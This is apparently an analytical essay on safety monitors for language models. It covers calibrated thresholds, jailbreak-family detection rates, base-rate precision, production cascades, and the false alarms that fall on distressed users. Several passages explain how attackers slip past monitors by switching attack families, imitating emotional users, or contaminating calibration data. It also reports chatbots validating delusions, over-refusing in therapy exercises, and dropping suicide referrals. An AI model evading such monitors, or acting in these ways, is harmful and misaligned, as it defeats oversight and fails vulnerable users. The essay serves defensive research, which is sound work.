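Harmless users can violate the first assumption by bringing new subjects to the model, and the provider can violate it by updating the model, but neither is trying to defeat the monitor. Attackers can deliberately violate the second assumption by switching to a method missing from the provider's collection. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.33 misses 20% of attacks. If attackers found a method whose scores averaged 1.17 instead of 3.17, the monitor would miss 88% of those attacks, while the false alarm rate would stay the same. Collecting more of the old attacks would only make the estimate of the 20% miss rate more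 precise.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes both guarantees, and its authors knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed a miss rate. In their test, the miss rate stayed within its limit, though strict limits led to many false alarms. But the test measured how well the monitor detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and a model that makes a mistake isn't trying to hide it. Skalse and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on rewritten prompts, which suggests that deliberate evasion is harder to catch.

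A miss guarantee is still useful for known attacks, for example to check that a model update hasn't made the monitor worse at catching them. It may also conflict with the false alarm guarantee, because one threshold can satisfy both only if t is no higher than u. In the invented example, a 1% limit on false alarms and a 20% limit on misses are compatible for ordinary users but not for emotional ones.

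### Detection by attack family

A monitor can miss most attacks of one kind even when the attackers don't try to evade it. In their November 2026 study, Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve published families of jailbreaks without adapting them to the detectors. The table gives results for their MTK detector. The thresholds come from real users' prompts, with a 5% target for false alarms, because thresholds from curated prompts had flagged too many real users.

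| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| False alarms on real users | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The lowest figure in each column is a better guide than the average to the protection a provider gets, because an attacker who can try several families will end up using one that works. The average applies to an attacker who picks a family at random.

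On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for the SAA family but detected only 11.4% of those attacks, because their scores lay close together just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold raised detection to 100% and the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, which meant 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. A provider can recognise this seemingly good trade-off only after seeing the attacks. A small adjustment would not have helped on Llama-3, where the study describes the failure to detect SAA as stable.

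With a 1% budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, averaged 41.6% detection over the twelve families. MTK had a higher average AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but detected only 17.4%.

These figures count attack prompts, including some that would have failed anyway. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on. But the study didn't test attackers who adapt to a detector, who should do better than those who reuse published prompts.

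The obvious response to a missed family is to add examples of it to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling SAA, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary harmful ones left SAA detection at 0.2%, so the new examples caused the improvement.

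On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 44% to 32% and the average for the other families from 47% to about 10%. (The 100% for Mistral in the table was partly luck, since the rate ranged from 0% to 100% with other random draws of the reference prompts.) A provider that adds examples of one attack therefore has to retest the detector on all the others.

### Does the score measure intent or topic?

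A security analyst studying malware and a criminal preparing to use it may write about the same things in similar words. If a monitor's score mostly reflects the topic, the analyst will set off as many alarms as the criminal.

*The Entanglement Wall*, the July 2026 study by Dominik Schwarz, tests this with 450 pairs of requests. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The requests in each pair share a topic and a similar form, but only one asks for help doing harm.

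For each of five models, Schwarz built a simple probe from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in general collections. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, which controlled misses rather than false alarms. He then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the pairs.

On the main set of 70 pairs, the monitors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless requests paired with them. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a provider that relied on XSTest would have had no warning of these false alarms.

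The scores did contain some information about intent, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores also varied by topic, so a harmless request on one topic could outscore a harmful request on another. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other pairs from the same set, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

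Other probes trained on the same general data made the opposite error. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The activations can support a better decision. For three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on activations from labelled pairs. These reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. However, a classifier that used only the words of the requests reached 0.955 on held-out pairs, so much of the difference was visible in the text.

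The pairs are artificial and deliberately difficult, so their false alarm rates don't predict the rates on live traffic. But they suggest what training data a monitor needs. For example, to handle emotional users, a provider could pair sincere disclosures with harmful requests made in equally emotional language.

### Monitors against the model's own refusals

Most chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor is most useful when it catches those the model would answer. In October 2026, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by treating each model's refusals as a detector. They counted how many harmless prompts a model refused, set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts, and compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the refusals caught.

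The test covered 15 open models and 38 ways of scoring their activations. It used 1,712 harmful requests, most of them reworded to seem less harmful, and 536 harmless requests that resembled attacks or contained alarming words. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests.

Many of the monitors were versions of Latent Guard, an earlier design that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. Mishra and colleagues computed its score both at the end of the user's instruction and just before the model's reply.

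| Detector | Harmful prompts caught at the refusal's false alarm rate (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe with more training data, end of the instruction | 31.5% |
| Text-only classifier with the same data as the linear probe | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 39.5% |

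Latent Guard did better just before the reply, but by then the activations may reflect what the model is about to do. To check, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. On these prompts, let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals, and π_BA the same for B. They then computed

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Π would be zero if both scores measured the same property of the prompt, because any ranking that fitted A's refusals would fit B's equally badly. A positive Π means each score tends to follow its own model's decision. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.45.

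The better score thus largely predicts whether the model will refuse, so it will tend to be low for a harmful request that the model is not close to refusing. It can still detect more harmful prompts than refusal does, because it is graded and so also catches cases in which the model nearly refused. With the median figures, Latent Guard missed 6% of the harmful prompts that the model refused, which lowers its detection rate relative to refusal by 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 percentage points. It flagged 18% of those the model answered, which raises the rate by 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points.

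Even that gain may be overstated, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

The title's conclusion is fair for the mixture of prompts as a whole, but monitors did help in one case. When a harmful request came with a persuasive justification, the models refused only 4.7% of the time, while the best monitor at the end of the instruction caught 26%. With simpler rewordings, the models refused 65%, and most of those monitors caught less. The experiment tested only fairly simple monitors. About 24 flagged harmless prompts determined each threshold, so small differences mean little.

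In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) attributes much of the overlap between alarms and refusals to explicit wording, which makes both more likely. Training a monitor on less explicit versions of harmful requests reduced the overlap but had drawbacks on harmless text.

### Imitation and contaminated calibration data

Group-wise thresholds give emotional users a looser limit, so attackers can benefit by posing as emotional users. The remedy is to base leniency on something hard to fake. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes such a scheme for security work. Both a code's owner and a thief can ask for help finding vulnerabilities in it, so OpenAI bases wider access on identity and trust.

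Identity checks suit security professionals better than people in distress, who may have chosen a chatbot to stay anonymous. A provider could instead keep one threshold for everyone but respond more gently, for example with a second check, when an alarm goes off in a conversation that looks emotional. An attacker would then gain little by imitating distress, because the conversation would still get as much scrutiny as any other.

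There is some theory behind raising the cost of imitation. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study guarantees for cases that change in response to the deployed rule. They describe the strength of the response by a number L such that

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where d(f, g) is the distance between two rules, D(f) and D(g) are the distributions of cases that result from them, and TV is the total variation distance. If L is below 1, a useful guarantee is possible once the rule and people's responses have settled, but the data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)². That is four times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

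If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a useful result in every such environment. The proof constructs two environments that look almost the same under any rule the provider tries but settle at opposite extremes. The provider can't tell them apart from a limited sample, so the only safe prediction is one that allows every answer. In one of the paper's examples, people alter their data in inverse proportion to the cost of doing so. Identity checks may help by raising that cost.

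The theory covers the point at which users' responses to the threshold settle, which may never come if attackers keep inventing new methods. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) also allows for people who alter their inputs in response to the threshold. It assumes that altering an input doesn't change its correct label, which is reasonable for an attack in disguise.

Calibration data from live traffic may contain unnoticed attacks, which usually raise the threshold and so let more attacks through. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) propose having people check the highest-scoring calibration cases and remove only the confirmed attacks. They tested this on six image datasets where 3% of the calibration cases were outliers, the equivalent of attacks. With the false alarm rate limited to 1%, the uncleaned data gave a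 rate of only 0.5%. Checking 50 cases brought it back to 1.0% and raised the detection rate by about half.

Discarding the highest scores without checking them raised the false alarm rate to 2.7%, because it also removed harmless cases. In a chat service, many of those would be conversations with emotional users, who would then face more false alarms. The proof for the version that checks scores before discarding them requires the number of checks to be at most α(n + 1), where α is the allowed false alarm rate and n is the number of calibration cases. Making 50 checks with α at 1% therefore requires about 5,000 calibration cases.

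Contamination does little harm to the false alarm guarantee itself. With n₀ harmless cases and n₁ attacks in the calibration set, the bound that Bashari and colleagues prove is never higher than

α · (1 + n₁ / (n₀ + 1)).

In the worst case, every attack in the set scores at or below the threshold. With one attack for every 19 harmless cases, this would raise a 1% limit only to about 1.05%.

### What a weak monitor can add

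Defenders of activation monitors can reply that a monitor doesn't have to catch most attacks by itself. Suppose an existing safeguard catches 60% of attacks and a monitor catches 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, compared with 40% for the safeguard alone. But if the monitor catches only attacks that the safeguard already catches, the two together still miss 40%.

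Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of an activation probe and a separate classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers. When they calibrated every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than a combination of separate classifiers that used more compute. Kramár and colleagues say that probes effectively complement other classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, although both kinds still struggle when the data change.

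The results by attack family also support this argument. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple text-only detector that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is. With a 1% budget, its detection rate averaged only 9% to 17% across the twelve families, worse than most of the internal detectors. But on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt, while the internal detectors caught at most 0.2% of them.

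The strongest opposing evidence is the overlap between what monitors catch and what the model itself refuses. A provider should therefore measure how many attacks a monitor catches that the provider's other safeguards miss, much as Karne recommends reporting detection on requests that the model would answer. The provider should also compare options at the same total false alarm rate. Two safeguards with a 1% rate each can together interrupt up to 2% of harmless users. Lowering the first safeguard's threshold instead of adding a second might catch as many extra attacks with the same number of interruptions.

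## What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a monitor that catches most of them can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. But a reviewer looking at a flagged conversation needs to know how likely it is to be an attack. This is the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

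### From error rates to precision

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Attacks that set off an alarm make up a share π · d of all conversations, and harmless conversations that do so make up (1 − π) · f. By Bayes' theorem,

precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f).

In the invented example, π is 0.0001. At the threshold of 2.33, d is 0.80 and f is 0.017. The monitor raises 17,079 alarms a day, of which 80 are correct, so its precision is about 0.5%.

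Such an alarm still multiplies the odds of an attack by d / f, or about 47, which raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 213. That chance is high enough to justify a closer look, but hardly high enough to justify a refusal.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers log a million records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that precision to 58%, so precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

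The precision a monitor needs depends on who receives its alarms. In a longer version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that security staff would soon ignore a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had tested it with intrusion alarms.

Requiring half of all alarms to be real attacks is a strict standard for the hypothetical monitor. If it still caught 80 attacks a day, it could raise only 80 false alarms among 999,900 harmless conversations, a rate of about 0.008%. By the minimum-sample formula, certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 37,400 harmless conversations. People would also have to check the highest-scoring ones for attacks, because a random sample of that size contains three or four on average, and one with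 a high score could push the threshold up. Unnoticed attacks barely affect a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, but 0.008% is lower than the base rate of attacks, which is 0.01%.

The invented monitor can reach 50% precision only by missing nearly every attack.

| Threshold (all figures invented) | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision | Emotional users' share of false alarms |
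|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | about 80,100 | 95 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 2.33 | about 17,000 | 80 | 0.5% | 44% |
| 3.62 | about 640 | 33 | 5% | 78% |
| 5.26 | about 2 | about 2 | 50% | 96% |

Two bell curves of this width would need means 4.62 apart to give 80% detection with a 0.008% false alarm rate. The mean score for adversaries is only 3.17 above the mean for ordinary users and 1.88 above the mean for emotional ones.

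### Who receives the false alarms

Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate for distressed users, but it also makes them a larger share of the remaining false alarms. Hardly any ordinary user scores above 3.62, so most of the harmless users who do are in distress. A provider that raised its threshold to improve precision could truthfully report fewer false alarms for everyone, while its reviewers found that almost every false alarm involved a distressed user.

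An average guarantee doesn't reveal this. At the threshold of 2.33, emotional users are 5% of traffic and receive 44% of the false alarms, yet the overall rate is 1.7%, so the monitor meets a guarantee of at most 2%. If a group makes up a share w of harmless traffic and has a false alarm rate f_g, it adds w · f_g to the overall rate. A guarantee at level α therefore implies only that

f_g ≤ α / w.

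For emotional users in the invented example, that limit is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. A group that makes up less than 2% of harmless traffic has no limit, so the monitor could flag every member and still meet the guarantee, provided it flagged few enough other people.

### How the right threshold depends on the intervention

If alarms trigger refusals, the hypothetical monitor turns away about 212 harmless users for every attack it stops. If alarms go to human reviewers who spend five minutes on each, the provider needs almost 180 people working eight-hour days, and each reviewer will find an attack about once every 18 hours of reviewing. Axelsson's worry about inattentive staff applies fully to these reviewers.

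A classifier can check the thousandth false alarm as carefully as the first. The expected-cost rule favours a low threshold where a false alarm does little harm, so a provider can use a cascade, in which a sensitive monitor passes suspicious conversations to a slower classifier and the provider interrupts users only if both agree.

Suppose the second classifier flags 90% of the attacks that reach it and 1% of the harmless conversations, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. With the monitor's threshold at 2.33, the cascade catches 72 attacks a day and raises about 170 false alarms, so precision rises from 0.5% to 30%. If the monitor's threshold is lowered to 1.53, the cascade catches about 85 attacks but raises about 800 false alarms, and precision is about 10%.

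The assumption that the two classifiers err independently is hardest to justify for emotional users, because both may mistake distress for manipulation. If the second classifier flags 5% of the emotional users who reach it, false alarms rise from 170 to about 470, and four in five of those fall on emotional users. A cascade can therefore improve overall precision while this group still receives most of the refusals.

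### Cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a cascade that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned language model, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the language model at 45%.

The team ran this system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, roughly one in 110 escalated cases. Anthropic's 2025 paper on the original Constitutional Classifiers reported a refusal rate of 0.38%.

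That comparison flatters the new design somewhat. The researchers also measured their own build of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic.

| Version | Refusals on production traffic | Compute, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks on input and output | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
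| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production cascade, starting with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system refuses about a third less often than the 0.073% build. It refuses slightly more often than the cascade of two language models but needs about an eighth of the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers on WildChat. They set the single classifier that reads the whole exchange to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused 0.038% of production traffic. This threshold from public data erred toward fewer refusals, unlike the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues took from curated prompts. For the cascade of two language models, they calibrated the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of their stored attack examples, and at that setting it sent about 10% of traffic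 to the second stage.

The 0.05% flag rate includes any real attacks that were flagged, so it isn't the same as a false alarm rate. Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. With the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000, at most one refusal in five and one escalation in 550 would be correct. The paper gives neither precision nor refusal rates for separate groups of users. The team found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may get more of this monitor's false alarms than people in distress do.

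Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues treat a conversation as harmless if it scores at or below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores at or above the upper one. Only conversations in between go to a language model. When they deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with the probe or the language model alone, but past a certain point, deferring more cases increased the error. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which implies deferring far fewer cases than 8%. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

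In the invented example, thresholds of 1.53 and 3.62 would also defer about 8% of conversations to the second check. But the monitor would classify the 500 emotional users a day who score above 3.62 as attackers without that check. A provider that wants to protect these users should send high-scoring conversations to the second check too, as Anthropic does.

The second check also has to be better than the first at telling attacks from harmless requests that resemble them. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of short harmless requests that resembled attacks and 20% of multi-turn ones, while the probe flagged 7% and 11%. Gemini missed fewer multi-turn attacks, 14% against the probe's 26%. Adding a language model to a cascade could therefore catch more attacks but make things worse for harmless users whose requests resemble attacks.

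### How common distress is

The invented example assumes that 5% of conversations come from emotional users. Published estimates range from far below 5% to slightly above it, depending on what researchers count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three overlapping kinds of serious risk.

| Sign of risk in ChatGPT use, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
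|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages also include implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Whether a monitor makes decisions per user or per message changes the base rate and therefore the precision. A monitor for suicidal intent with 80% detection and 1% false alarms would have a precision of about 11% if it made one decision per user each week, but only 4% if it made one per message. OpenAI says useful detection requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

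More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality.

Broader definitions give much higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection, and another in which users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of young people, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available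 Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such figures differ because they measure different things.

A provider therefore has to define the group before protecting it. If the invented example counted only the most vulnerable users, who account for one conversation in 300, the threshold of 2.33 would give an overall false alarm rate of 1.05%, and the group would receive about 5% of the false alarms instead of 44%. Each of these users would still be 15 times as likely as an ordinary user to set off a false alarm.

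### What an unwarranted interruption can do

The best direct evidence on refusals comes from a small study, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than when he was young, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He said this made the conversation feel unsupportive and watched. A woman who asked about a prayer ritual said that "the safety model pops up" to tell her it couldn't break curses.

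Interviewees described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend. One woman with a disability said that chatbots let her save her energy for the people in her life, and that without ChatGPT she would only be more alone. Gentler wording didn't always help, and she came to prefer blunt refusals because a safety rule was harder to recognize when it was phrased as ordinary conversation. She also feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door.

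In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call this kind of damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that suddenly ending an emotional conversation can feel like abandonment and discourage people from seeking help again. They propose the concept and a gentler way to refuse, and they state that the paper doesn't present accumulated evidence.

Cautious responses can also interfere with the help a user came for. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models sometimes interrupted the exercise to calm the patient or inserted crisis resources into it. In the most severe scenarios, three models' scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33, although all four models still scored almost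 perfectly on acknowledging feelings. Language models did the scoring. The harmful responses came from the models' training rather than a monitor, but a monitor that triggered the same responses would presumably do the same damage.

The study by Tang and colleagues also supports the other side. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated refusals at 4.07 and users at 3.64, so neither group found them clearly harmful on average. Participants rated the long-term effects better than the immediate ones. One man who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided it had been right, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital. The professionals generally defended referral to human care because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take a chatbot's answer. The scenarios came mainly from online complaints, so the ratings may understate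 how well people take refusals.

### What a missed warning can do

The harm from failing to raise an alarm can be far worse. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews press reports of people who developed delusions, harmed themselves or died by suicide after intensive conversations with chatbots. These reports can't establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it. Sharma and colleagues confirmed part of the pattern in ordinary use, finding Claude conversations in which the model emphatically endorsed stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual identities. Some users apparently acted on conspiracy theories the model had validated.

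OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

A referral at the first sign of danger isn't enough either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, and in 99.7% of cases it did so in its first reply. The average number of refusals before a chatbot dropped the subject ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version gave up sooner.

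Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. While the user was declining help, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 2% of its replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies. Still, chatbots that gave up sooner tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to ask what is keeping a person from seeking help, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help did this. Nepal and colleagues say the right amount of persistence is unknown. Their simulated user also repeated fixed lines, while a real person might explain or relent.

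### Weighing the two errors for emotional users

None of these studies measures how much harm the average false alarm or miss does to a distressed user, so a provider can't use them to calculate the ratio of the two harms. The worst outcome of a miss is clearly more serious than that of a false alarm, but false alarms are probably far more common. The provider can still choose an intervention that does little harm when the alarm is wrong and some good when it is right.

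A refusal does badly on both counts. In the hypothetical case where the model's own replies turn harmful in 1,000 emotional conversations a day, refusing at the threshold of 2.33 would cut off those 1,000 users and 6,500 others. Correcting the reply and continuing the conversation would help the 1,000, and most of the others might not notice.

OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to safer models is one version of this. In its October 2025 tests, clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. These figures compare two models on deliberately hard cases and don't measure how users fared after a switch. Clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Users may resent the change. One of Tang's interviewees recognized hard refusals because they sounded unlike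 the main system, and called them "corporate". A provider that switches models should at least tell users that it does so.

More context can reduce false alarms and missed cases at the same time, which moving a threshold can't. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. With these notes and additional training, safe responses improved by 39% in internal tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is encouraging, but an average could easily hide a change for the small group in distress. The notes also require the company to store sensitive information about users.

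A provider should be careful about using ratings to adjust the threshold. User appeals draw attention to false alarms but not to misses, and ratings have the same bias. Users may be pleased when a model confirms their delusions, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A provider that relied on appeals and ratings would keep raising the threshold.
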